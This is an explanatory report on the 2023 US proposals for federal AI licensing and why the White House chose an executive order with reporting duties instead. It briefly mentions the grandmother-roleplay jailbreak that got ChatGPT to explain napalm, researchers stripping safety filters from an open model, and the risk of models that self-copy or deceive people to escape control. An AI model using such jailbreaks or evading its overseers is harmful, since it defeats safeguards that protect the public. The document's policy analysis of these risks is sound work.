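# The 2023 proposals for federal AI licensing in the United States, and why the White House did not adopt one

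## Licenses, reporting rules and executive orders in US law

Federal AI licensing would require a company to get the US government's permission before building or releasing the most powerful AI models. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, asked Congress for such a system. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a framework that included one, and a number of researchers also argued for licenses. President Biden's White House chose a weaker measure, an executive order that required developers to report on their most capable models but let them build and release those models without a license.

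Three explanations recur for why the White House did not adopt a licensing requirement: no statute authorized one, the AI industry was divided or opposed, or nobody could say precisely what to license. Judging between them requires some ordinary administrative law, mainly how a license differs from weaker controls and how a statute differs from an executive order.

### From voluntary commitments to licenses

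Governments can control a product more or less tightly, and the useful thing to ask about any control is what it lets officials stop.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to keep. It gives the government no power to block or delay a product launch. If the company breaks the promise, officials can complain, and the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, can investigate whether the promise misled consumers.

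A reporting requirement is a legal duty to give the government specified information, and it does not restrict the activity being reported. Makers of medical devices, for example, must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, 2024). Officials can punish a company for failing to report or for reporting falsely, but they need some other legal power to stop the product, however alarming a truthful report may be. Even the duty to report can go unenforced. The same paper cites a study of clinical trials, whose sponsors must record their results in a federal database. Almost 55 percent of the sampled trials broke the rules, although late reporting could bring penalties of thousands of dollars a day, and officials had been reluctant to punish anyone. Reporting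 also differs from public disclosure, because a report may stay in government files. A policy brief, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023), uses "disclosure" only for information that developers share with the public.

Registration is a duty to tell the government who you are and what you do, with no need for approval. Under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, a person who agrees to act for a foreign government or other foreign principal must register with the Justice Department within ten days. Willful violations can bring up to five years in prison. The government can stop people from operating without registering, but it cannot turn away someone who files a complete and truthful form. Most proposals for AI registration work the same way. They would create a government database of developers and models and ban the operation of unregistered models.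 *AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes a minimal registry and rules out licensing requirements.

A rule's official name is a poor guide to whether it is a license. The Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides, but it first weighs their costs and benefits and decides whether to approve them, so pesticide registration is really a license. Guha and colleagues concede that the distinction is often blurry, and that a disclosure rule can work like a license or a ban if few companies can afford to comply. A practical test is whether an official may reject an applicant who has supplied all the required information.

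An audit checks a company's claims by comparing its records or systems with a set of requirements and documenting the result. The auditor may be an employee, a customer or an independent outsider. An audit doesn't stop anything by itself, so a law has to attach a consequence, such as a ban on using unaudited systems. New York City bans the use of AI hiring tools that have not had a bias audit. The law was due to take effect in January 2023, but the city delayed enforcement twice because so many people asked what the audit had to measure. Audits depend on agreed standards, which can take a long time to develop. American companies had financial audits from the mid-nineteenth century, but regulators standardized the accounting behind them only after the crash of 1929. Guha and colleagues warn that if standards are loose and the audited company hires the auditor, the auditor may approve the company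 without real scrutiny.

A license is government permission to do something that is otherwise prohibited. A company must obtain it before acting, and the government can refuse, condition or withdraw it. A company under a reporting rule may go ahead while officials read its report, but a company that needs a license has to wait for their approval. Officials can therefore stop a product they judge too dangerous before anyone uses it. American regulators license nuclear reactors, vaccines and some exports on this basis. Licensing takes a good deal of government work, since officials have to review each application and defend each refusal.

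### What a licensing regime needs: the example of new drugs

The best-known federal license is the FDA's approval of a new drug. Gary Marcus, a New York University professor, told senators in 2023 that the agency could be a model for regulating AI, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Drug approval has five parts that a licensing regime for any product would need.

The *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938) defines what needs approval. It bars anyone from putting a "new drug" on the interstate market without an approval in effect. The term covers, roughly, any drug that experts do not already generally recognize as safe and effective for the use on its label. Each approval therefore covers a particular product for particular uses. The ban applies to distribution, so a company can invent a compound and test it on animals without this approval. Separate FDA rules cover trials in people.

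A licensing system also needs a standard, so that applicants know what to prove and officials cannot refuse on a whim. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications*, the FDA approves a new drug once it finds that the drug meets the statutory standards for safety, effectiveness, manufacturing and labeling. The company carries the burden of proof. The U.S. Code's *Food and Drugs* title requires its application to include full reports of its investigations, the drug's composition and the methods of making it. Since every drug has risks, reviewers ask whether the benefits outweigh them for the intended patients. According to FDA's *Development & Approval Process*, when a disease is life-threatening and has no other therapy, the agency may accept risks that it would reject in a drug for a milder condition.

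Under the 1938 law, a new drug application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the government objected, and the only test was safety. In 1962 Congress added a requirement to prove effectiveness and required the FDA to approve a drug before it could be sold.

At the FDA, a team of physicians, statisticians, chemists, pharmacologists and other scientists in the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research decides whether to approve a drug. They review the company's data but do not test the drug themselves. The regulations give them 180 days for a first round of review, which the agency and the applicant can agree to adjust. The FDA then sends the applicant either an approval or a letter explaining why it cannot yet approve the drug.

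The agency must also be able to refuse and revoke approval. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Refusal to approve an NDA* (a new drug application) requires it to give the applicant written notice and the opportunity for a hearing. On similar terms, the government must later withdraw approval if new evidence shows that the drug is unsafe, if there turns out to be too little evidence that it works, or if the application contained an untrue statement of material fact. It may also withdraw approval from a company that repeatedly fails to keep the required records. When a drug poses an imminent hazard to public health, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend approval immediately and hold the hearing afterwards. Congress did not let the secretary delegate this power. If the FDA approves a drug early, based on a measure that only predicts a benefit to patients, the maker must run further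 trials, and the agency may withdraw approval if those trials fail.

The last part is a penalty for going ahead without permission. The U.S. Code's *Prohibited acts* section makes it an offense to distribute a new drug in violation of the approval rule. The *Injunction proceedings* section lets a federal court order the seller to stop, and the penalty section after it sets a maximum of a year in prison, a $1,000 fine, or both. For a repeat offense, or one with intent to defraud or mislead, the limits rise to three years and $10,000.

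Some AI products are regulated as medical devices and already need the FDA's permission. Guha and colleagues report that 950 had approval by August 2024, the earliest dating from 1995. Each has a stated medical use, so reviewers know what to test. The 2023 proposals concerned general-purpose models, and what to license and what standard to apply were still open to argument.

### Where an agency's power comes from

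Congress gave the FDA these powers by statute, and a federal agency can do only what a statute allows. To become law, a bill must pass both the House and the Senate and then be signed by the president, or two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override a veto. In the Senate, most bills also need 60 of the 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, the practice of blocking a bill by refusing to end debate. In May 2023, the law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) pointed to the 60-vote threshold and noted that a Republican-led House would also have to take up any AI bill from the Democratic-led Senate. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a much milder proposal that would have made companies assess certain automated systems for bias and other harms, had no Republican co-sponsors in the previous Congress.

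The Constitution forbids spending from the Treasury without an appropriation by Congress, so a licensing agency needs a budget as well as legal powers. A statute can create the agency without funding the staff who review applications.

An agency can fill in the details of its statute through regulations, such as the FDA's timetable for first reviews, but it cannot change the statute. When a commenter feared that a waiver provision in FDA's *new drug and antibiotic regulations part 3* would let companies sell new products without adequate clinical data, the agency answered that it could not waive statutory requirements. An agency that wants to regulate something new must also find the authority in existing law. Under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, that authority must be clear if the decision has vast economic or political significance.

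An executive order is a written directive from the president to the executive branch. It needs no vote in Congress, so it can be issued quickly. A president can use one to set priorities and deadlines and to direct agencies to use powers they already have. An order cannot give an agency powers that Congress has not granted, or appropriate money. In the classic case, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary in 1952 to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court struck down the order in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him that power.

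Biden's order on AI, Executive Order 14110, formally stayed within this limit. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, count more than 100 specific actions that it assigned to over 50 federal entities. The order encouraged independent regulatory agencies to act but set them no deadlines; presidents have traditionally not commanded these agencies in this way. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute, to require private companies to report on certain models. Executive orders are also easier to undo than statutes, since a later president can revoke one with a signature.

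A president who wanted to require AI licenses in 2023 could either find an existing statute that let an agency forbid building or releasing a model, or ask Congress to pass a new one.

### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, so a 2023 frontier model stops being one once newer models surpass it. Some definitions also include danger. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks) whose capabilities could be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Danger is closer to what a regulator cares about, but it is harder to measure before the model exists.

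Training compute is easier to measure. A model consists of parameters, numbers that determine its output, and training adjusts them using a very large body of text. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations this takes, mostly multiplications and additions. For a standard language model, a good approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training run. Each token requires about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate the corrections to the parameters. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, N counts only those. Training a model with one trillion parameters on ten trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

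A compute threshold is a legal cut-off based on the total number of operations used to train a model. The 2023 order set its main threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Harris and Jaikaran cite researchers' estimates that this was more than any model had used up to then, with OpenAI's GPT-4 just below it. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would need about 7,900 years to reach 10²⁶, and 25,000 such chips would need just under four months. The total is easy to confuse with the speed of the hardware because the abbreviation FLOPS often means operations *per second*. Guha and colleagues expand it that way even when they discuss thresholds, which count the total. Compute thresholds appeal to lawmakers because a developer can estimate the total before training starts, but it is only a loose proxy for what the finished model can do.

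### Timeline

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Senate held its hearing on AI oversight on May 16, 2023, the companies made their voluntary commitments in July, and Senators Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework in September. President Biden issued the executive order on October 30, 2023.

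## The licensing plans of 2023

Several people proposed AI licenses in 2023, but their plans were not all the same. The useful questions about each plan are who would need a license, for what activity, on what conditions and from whom, and whether the government could later revoke it.

### The hearing of May 16, 2023

Most of the main ideas came up at one Senate hearing. Blumenthal chaired the Judiciary subcommittee that held it, and Hawley was its senior Republican. The witnesses were Altman, Marcus and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Blumenthal opened by playing a fake recording of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Several senators said that Congress had failed to regulate social media in time and should not repeat the mistake with AI. Senator Richard Durbin, the chair of the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming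 to the Senate to plead for regulation, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023).

### Altman: a license above a capability threshold

Altman gave more than one version of his proposal, and the wording changed in important ways. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) suggested that the government consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above some threshold of capabilities, along with incentives to comply. A government could therefore have followed this advice by requiring only registration, which would have given it no power to stop a model. He also called for companies to test their models before release, both internally and with outsiders, and to publish the results. A broad group of experts and organizations would write and update the safety standards.

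In his spoken opening, he left out registration and told the senators that the government might consider licensing and testing requirements, again for the development and release of models above a capability threshold. The suggestion was still tentative, but he became firmer under questioning.

Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI with nuclear power, saying that nobody can build a nuclear plant without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He asked whether Altman's tools should need a license too, and Altman replied that OpenAI had been calling for this. Graham then proposed an agency that issues licenses and can take them away, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Altman agreed that the agency should clearly be able to revoke licenses.

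Altman gave the fullest version of his plan to Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana, who asked each witness for two or three specific reforms in plain English. Altman proposed a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities." The agency could withdraw licenses and would enforce safety standards. Before release, a model would have to pass tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether it can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. Altman would also require independent experts to audit models against the standards, including their percentage scores on particular questions. This would be a full licensing system, with most of the parts of drug approval and outside auditors in addition to the agency's own staff.

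Altman was less clear about when a company would need the license. His written statement covered both development and release, but he told Kennedy that the tests would come before release. Later Hawley asked about an open letter that had called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Altman opposed the pause and said that what mattered was audits, red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model fail or do harm) and safety standards that a model must pass before training. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so a license to train would have to depend on something else, such as the developer's security, the test results of its earlier models or the amount of computing power it planned to use.

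Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked Altman to define what the law would cover. Altman said that a compute threshold would be the easiest way, though perhaps not the best. Congress would have to allow for changes to the threshold, because more efficient algorithms let developers get the same capabilities from less compute, and a fixed threshold would gradually miss dangerous models. Altman preferred a capability threshold, which he thought would be harder to define but more accurate. Lawmakers would choose which capabilities required a license, and developers of weaker models could continue under lighter rules.

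Ossoff asked Altman which capabilities he meant. Altman wanted to send a considered list later, but when pressed he named the ability to influence a person's behavior or beliefs and the ability to help create novel biological agents. The biological threshold is fairly narrow, but the persuasion threshold is broad. Existing chatbots could already write persuasive text, and earlier in the hearing Altman had told Hawley that the ability of "these models" to manipulate and persuade was among his greatest concerns. A law would therefore have to say how much persuasion was too much. Ossoff also asked whether the government should forbid the release of a system capable of some harmful act or only the act itself. Altman wanted limits on both.

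Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii said she could not imagine a licensing scheme for a technology so vast, and added that the government would not need one just to make companies label AI-generated images. Altman agreed. He wanted licensing to cover models that might come later, rather than existing ones, as companies moved toward artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people across most intellectual work). He did not know how long that would take.

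He also did not want it to cover many companies. He told Senator Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, that regulatory pressure should fall mainly on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. An agency could do damage, he said, by slowing American companies until China or someone else overtook them, or by imposing burdens that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not. He wanted to leave room for startups, independent researchers and open-source projects, which publish their models for others to use and modify. But he added that a smaller model could still cause great harm and that its developers would have to comply with some rules.

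### Marcus: review before and after release

Marcus also supported a licensing agency, but his license would cover releasing products, not training models. A company would have to make a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the product's benefits outweigh its harms. Scientifically qualified outside reviewers would then decide whether the company had dealt with the risks well enough. Research could continue without permission. Marcus had signed the open letter calling for a pause, but he told Hawley that the moratorium he cared about was on deployment without a good safety case.

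He proposed using the number of users as the trigger. He told Kennedy that someone should look at a product before a company introduces it to 100 million people. A company could release a product to one million or 10 million people and learn about its risks on that scale. The number of users is much easier to measure than a capability, and it suits harms that grow with the audience, such as false medical advice or political manipulation. It is a poor measure of other dangers, because a model that could help build a biological weapon might need only one malicious user to cause harm. A developer also cannot limit the number of users once it publishes a model for anyone to download.

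Marcus's example of a worrying product was AutoGPT, a free program that let a language model write code and use the internet with little supervision. People outside OpenAI built it a few weeks after the company released plugins for ChatGPT. Marcus thought an outside agency should seek reassurance about cybersecurity before anyone released such a product. A license required only for frontier models would not have covered AutoGPT, because its makers had not trained a new one.

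Marcus proposed both review before release and monitoring afterwards. A "nimble" agency would follow products in use and have the authority to recall them, so the decision would not be left to the company. He told Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, that Microsoft's handling of its chatbot Sydney had led him to move from writing about the technical side of AI to working on policy. Microsoft released Sydney in February 2023, and it advised a *New York Times* reporter to get a divorce. Meta had earlier withdrawn a troubled model called Galactica, and Marcus expected Microsoft to withdraw Sydney too, at least for a while, but it did not.

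Marcus described a larger agency than Altman did. He wanted a cabinet-level organization because he thought the risks were too numerous, and the technology too complicated and fast-moving, for existing agencies to handle separately. It would need an enforcement arm that could inspect models and their training data and run its own tests. He also wanted an international agency and government money for research on making AI trustworthy.

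Marcus complained in his written statement that companies' preferred plan was "trust us." OpenAI had endorsed independent audits before release, he wrote, but to his knowledge had never submitted to one. Altman said in his statement that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had made a preliminary evaluation of GPT-4's ability to act autonomously before its release. But OpenAI had arranged that evaluation itself, and no law would have stopped the release if the results had been bad.

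### Montgomery: rules for uses

Montgomery argued against regulating the technology itself. IBM instead proposed "precision regulation," which meant writing rules for particular uses of AI and making them stricter where the risks were higher. Her written statement, which Digital Watch reproduces, compares AI to a wrench. A person can use a wrench to assemble a desk or build an airplane, and the rules for desks and airplanes do not depend mainly on the wrench. In the same way, a chatbot that recommends restaurants should face lighter rules than a system that helps decide who gets credit, housing or a job.

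Congress would first define the high-risk uses. Companies would then have to assess how their systems performed in those uses, including whether they were biased, and attest that they had done so. They would tell people when they were dealing with an AI system, and developers would disclose technical information about their models and training data. Montgomery also thought companies should have internal safeguards, such as a senior official for AI ethics and an ethics board. She praised the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, which sorted AI systems by risk and banned some uses. Unless a use was banned, a company could go ahead without asking permission.

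Graham asked her whether the country needed an agency to regulate the technology, and she answered, "I don't think so." When he asked whether AI tools should require a license, she said that some of them potentially should, but she did not say which. Her written plan did not include a licensing requirement.

At the hearing, Hirono observed that the same AI tool can write a joke or help to commit election fraud, so she did not see how a regulator could sort general-purpose tools by use. This is a serious difficulty for the wrench comparison, because the developer of a general-purpose model does not know in advance what its customers will do with it. Under Montgomery's approach, the government can still punish the person who commits the fraud, but that offers little protection against irreversible harm. Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, also objected that the existing regulators Montgomery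 wanted to rely on lacked resources and many of the legal powers they would need. Montgomery agreed, and later told Booker that she could imagine the need for a specialized agency as well, though she still spoke of regulating uses.

### Doubts among the senators

Support at the hearing was broad for an agency but narrower for a license. Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker all backed an agency, according to Pillsbury. Graham also proposed a license, and Welch said that nobody should build an AI system without one, just as nobody builds a nuclear reactor without one. Kennedy called Marcus's proposal for review before release a good idea but said he was not sure he agreed with it. Hirono thought that any licensing scheme would need much more consideration.

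Hawley was the most skeptical, though he would back a licensing plan four months later. He said agencies usually end up controlled by the companies they regulate. As a simpler alternative, he suggested that Congress create a private right of action, which would let anyone harmed by generative AI sue the company. Marcus replied that lawsuits can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps. It was unclear, for example, how the law would treat someone who used AI to produce billions of pieces of misinformation. He was willing to keep lawsuits as one tool among others.

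Blumenthal instead warned that the companies' scientists would "run circles around" even ten new agencies if those agencies lacked money and expertise. He had spent most of his career in law enforcement, including 20 years as Connecticut's attorney general. He said he could think of five failures for every success in government regulation, and he included the FDA in that criticism. He ended the hearing without endorsing a license.

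### OpenAI's and Microsoft's plans after the hearing

On May 22, six days after the hearing, Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published a post called *Governance of superintelligence*. They thought that AI systems much more capable than artificial general intelligence would eventually require something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects countries' nuclear facilities. Any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, would come under an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards and restrict how developers deployed them. Companies could begin by adopting some of these measures voluntarily, and individual countries could then make them law.

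The post proposed no federal license for ordinary AI products. OpenAI wanted companies and open-source projects to be free to build models below a significant capability threshold without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits," which was consistent with what Altman had told Hirono. The IAEA is an odd model for a licensing body because it verifies that countries keep their promises about nuclear material, while national regulators such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission license the reactors.

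Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, published a more detailed plan on May 25. Its report *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* divided AI into applications, the models beneath them and the data centers that run the models. Microsoft mainly wanted courts and existing agencies to apply current law to applications. It proposed that a new government agency handle licenses for the models and the data centers.

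Developers of "highly capable" foundation models would need a license. They would notify the regulator before large training runs, assess the risk of dangerous or unexpected capabilities, have internal and external experts test each model at several points before release, and keep monitoring it afterward. Operators of the data centers that ran these models would need a separate license, which would depend on their cybersecurity, physical security and safety systems. Altman had not proposed anything like this second license at the hearing. The data center license would give the government a second place to intervene, since a developer without its own data center would have to find a licensed one.

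The blueprint also called for "safety brakes" on AI systems that control critical infrastructure such as the electricity grid, so that people could shut the systems down or take over. This separate requirement did not depend on how capable the model was.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Blumenthal and Hawley announced their Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act on September 8, 2023. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that Blumenthal called it the first tough and comprehensive blueprint for enforceable AI protections. The framework is a five-part list of goals, about a page long, not a draft law. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) reproduces the full text.

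The senators' first proposal is a license for companies developing either "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. This combined Altman's approach, based on what a model can do, with Montgomery's, based on how it is used. It also went further than either witness. Altman had said that current models did not need a license, but the proposal covered GPT-4, which was already on the market. Montgomery had asked mainly for assessments and disclosure. The text gives no compute threshold and does not define "sophisticated" or "high-risk," so the developer of a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 could not have told whether it needed a license.

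The framework is vaguest about what the license would permit. It would require covered companies to register with an independent oversight body, and it mentions "licensing requirements" without explaining how registration and licensing fit together. A company might need the license before training a model, before releasing it, or to stay in business. The framework refers to companies seeking licenses, which suggests that each company would hold one license for its whole operation, more like a bank's charter than the approval of a single drug.

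To get the license, a company would have to give the oversight body information about its models and maintain programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing its data and reporting harmful incidents. Altman had wanted models to pass specific tests. The framework requires testing but sets no required results, so a company with an excellent testing program might qualify even if its model's results were alarming. A later bill could have closed this gap by defining acceptable risk for the oversight body.

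The oversight body could audit companies that applied for licenses. It would cooperate with other enforcers, and the senators suggested letting state attorneys general enforce the rules too. It would track technical developments and the economic effects of AI, including on jobs. Its staff would follow strict conflict-of-interest rules to limit regulatory capture and the movement of people between the agency and the industry, a concern Hawley had raised in May.

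The framework does not mention revoking a license, though if a license depends on keeping certain programs, a company that drops them should presumably lose it. It would still have created a true license, because the oversight body could have refused a company that had no testing program.

Hawley's preference for lawsuits shaped the second part. Both the oversight body and private citizens could sue AI companies when their systems breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other legally recognized harms, so a company could hold a valid license and still lose a lawsuit. Congress would also make clear that AI is not covered by Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects online services from most liability for what their users post. Several senators at the May hearing had blamed that provision for the harms of social media. The framework thus combined the prevention that Altman's plan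 mainly relied on with Hawley's original idea of making companies pay for harm afterwards.

Congress could have passed any of the senators' other proposals without creating a license. The senators wanted export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and hardware from China, Russia and other adversaries. Developers would disclose essential information about their training data and their models' accuracy, limits and safety, and give independent researchers the data they needed to evaluate the models. People would have a right to know when they were dealing with an AI system and to have a human review important decisions. The oversight body would run a public database of models and serious incidents.

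Four days after the announcement, the subcommittee held another hearing. Miller reported in *Transcript* (2023) that the witnesses were Microsoft president Brad Smith, Nvidia chief scientist William Dally, and Boston University law professor Woodrow Hartzog. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of the year. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) noted news reports that the framework would become the basis of a bill. CSET's director had told a House committee in June that the country might need a new agency to license AI software, but CSET said Congress would have to define the key terms first.

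### Two bills for a digital platform agency

Some senators wanted a new agency for the entire digital economy. At the May hearing, Welch said that Congress could not keep up with technology and needed a permanent commission that could, like those it had created for the railroads and Wall Street. Two days later he and Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, reintroduced their Digital Platform Commission Act from the previous Congress. The bill would have created a five-member commission to write rules for online platforms. The commission could have designated the largest platforms "systemically important" and required them to accept audits of their algorithms. The 2023 version extended the definition of a platform to companies whose content is generated mainly by algorithms, which brought in services such as ChatGPT. But it did not require a license to build or release an AI model.

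Graham did propose licenses in the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, which he and Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2023. The bill would have required "dominant" platforms to get a license from an office within a new commission. The commission could have revoked the license of a company that repeatedly and seriously broke the law. The bill dealt mainly with competition, privacy and online harms. Because the license requirement depended on a company's size, Google and Meta would have needed a license even if they had never trained an AI model, while a small company with a very dangerous model would not have needed one.

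Graham had told Altman in May that he wanted a license the government could revoke, and his bill with Warren included one. The bill shows that revocable licenses for technology companies had some support in both parties. But it would have been poorly suited to controlling frontier models, because it was aimed at the largest technology companies and OpenAI was still fairly small in 2023.

### What became of the plans

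Congress enacted none of these plans. The Bennet–Welch and Warren–Graham bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework does not appear to have become a bill in that Congress. AGORA still listed it as a proposal when it collected its copy in September 2024, a year after the announcement. One part of the framework, denying AI companies the protection of Section 230, did have its own short bill, which Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced in June 2023. Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent that December, but Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked it by objecting.

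Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic majority leader, held nine closed meetings called AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023, at which senators heard from company heads, researchers, unions and civil rights groups. The first took place the day after the subcommittee's September hearing. In May 2024, a year after Altman's testimony, Schumer and three colleagues, two of them Republicans, published a "roadmap" for AI policy based on the forums. It recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research and development outside defense. It did not recommend a license or a new licensing agency. Its closest recommendation was that Senate committees work out when the law should require a model to be evaluated before deployment.

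Hawley and Blumenthal tried again on September 29, 2025, with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Unlike their framework, this was a bill, and it was much more precise. It covered AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the main threshold in Biden's 2023 order. The Department of Energy would run a testing program, and developers would have to take part and hand over information about their systems on request, including the models' parameters. Anyone who deployed a covered system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would also use what it learned to propose to Congress a permanent system of federal oversight.

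The bill is stricter than a reporting requirement, since a developer could not release a model without submitting to the tests. But it is weaker than the license the senators had proposed in 2023, because release would not depend on passing them. It also replaced the independent oversight body with an existing department, and the vague category of "sophisticated" models with a numerical threshold. Blumenthal and Hawley had narrowed the parts of their plan that had been hardest to define, and left the decision about a full license for later.

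Altman had moved further by May 8, 2025, when he testified before the Senate Commerce Committee, almost exactly two years after the first hearing. Cruz, by then the committee's chairman, asked how harmful it would be for the United States to copy Europe and create a heavy-handed process of prior approval for AI. Altman answered that it would be "disastrous." The question was leading, and his answer did not rule out a lighter process for the most dangerous models. He had also warned in 2023 that regulation might slow American companies down. But that year he had listed an agency with the power to grant and withdraw licenses as his first choice of reform, and in 2025 he spoke of approval before release as a threat to the country's lead.

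The table compares the plans as their authors presented them in 2023.

| Plan | Who would need a license | For what | Main conditions | From whom | Power to revoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 16 | Developers of future models above a capability threshold | Development and release, though the timing varied between his answers | Passing tests for dangerous capabilities; independent audits | A new federal agency | Yes |
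| Marcus, May 16 | Companies releasing AI products to roughly 100 million people | Wide release, with research left free | A safety case showing that benefits outweigh harms | A new federal agency, using outside scientists | Yes, including recall of products |
| Montgomery, May 16 | Nobody in general, but potentially the makers of some tools | High-risk uses | Impact assessments and disclosure, mostly without a license | Existing regulators | Not addressed |
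| OpenAI, May 22 | Projects approaching superintelligence, under international oversight | Development and deployment | Inspections, audits, safety tests and security | An international authority | It could restrict deployment |
| Microsoft, May 25 | Developers of highly capable models, and the data centers running them | Development and deployment | Notice of large training runs, risk assessments, testing and security | A new federal agency | Not detailed |
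| Blumenthal and Hawley, September 8 | Developers of sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses | Not specified | Programs for risk management, testing, data governance and incident reporting | An independent oversight body | Implied but not stated |
| Bennet and Welch, May 18 | Nobody | No license | Rules and audits for the largest platforms | A new commission | No license to revoke |
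| Warren and Graham, July | Dominant online platforms | Operating the platform | Obeying rules on competition, privacy and online harms | A licensing office in a new commission | Yes, for repeated and serious lawbreaking |

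## The case for requiring a license

The 2023 proposals said little about why the government should be able to block a model before release rather than only punish the company afterwards. The fullest argument for this is in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research nonprofit in Oxford, and 23 co-authors. Some of the co-authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though they did not all endorse every claim.

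Anderljung and his colleagues wanted special rules only for models that could do harm too severe to remedy adequately afterwards. Their examples were models that could help a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, produce highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, carry out catastrophic cyberattacks, or deceive people to escape their control. They did not think any model on the market in 2023 was this dangerous, but they thought the next generation might be and that regulators should prepare on that assumption.

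### Why frontier models are hard to control

Developers can predict fairly well how much a larger model's overall error rate will fall, but not which skills it will gain. Language models had improved quite suddenly at modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, although some researchers dispute that these jumps were real. Nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task, and users keep finding new abilities after release. Anderljung and the economist Anton Korinek noted in a January 2024 follow-up, also called *Frontier AI Regulation*, that researchers had used GPT-3 widely for nine months before anyone discovered that it solved problems better when told to think step by step. Customers can also train a model further on their own data or connect it to other software. A model that was harmless when its developer tested it may therefore become dangerous later.

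Known dangers are hard to control too. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find ways around the refusals. In April 2023 one user got ChatGPT to explain how to make napalm by asking it to pretend to be the user's late grandmother telling a bedtime story. Often the developer cannot tell whether a request is harmful, because a propagandist and an advertising agency may ask for the same paragraph. Stricter refusals also block legitimate users.

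Models also spread easily. In 2023 the most advanced ones cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to run, so many more people could misuse a model than could build one. Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted its parameters on several websites. Once other people have the parameters, the developer cannot monitor how they use the model, fix their copies or take them back. Anderljung and Korinek cite a study in which researchers removed the safety filters from one of Meta's open models for less than $200. Even if a company keeps its parameters secret, competitors often match its results within a year or two.

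### Standards, information and enforcement

The 2023 paper proposed three building blocks for regulation. Experts from industry, universities, government and civil society would write safety standards. Regulators would get information through reporting requirements, audits and protection for whistleblowers. The government would also need a way to make companies comply.

The proposed standards would require developers to test for dangerous capabilities, check how reliably they could control a model, and bring in outside experts. The results would determine whether and how a developer could release the model. After release, the developer would do a shorter assessment regularly, perhaps every three months, because users might find new ways to improve the model.

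The paper described voluntary certification as inadequate enforcement on its own. A regulator with power to fine companies or bar them from the market would be stronger, but it would usually act after a violation. The paper presented licensing as the strongest option because it would apply before a violation occurred.

A license to release a model would resemble drug approval. Anderljung and his colleagues thought the government might also need to license development, since thieves can steal a model before its release and a company may use a powerful model internally without selling it. To get a development license, a company might have to protect its models from theft and assess the risks before each new training run. They cited as precedents the special certificates for experimental aircraft and the Federal Select Agent Program, which requires laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens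 to register, vet their staff and accept inspections, even if they never sell a product.

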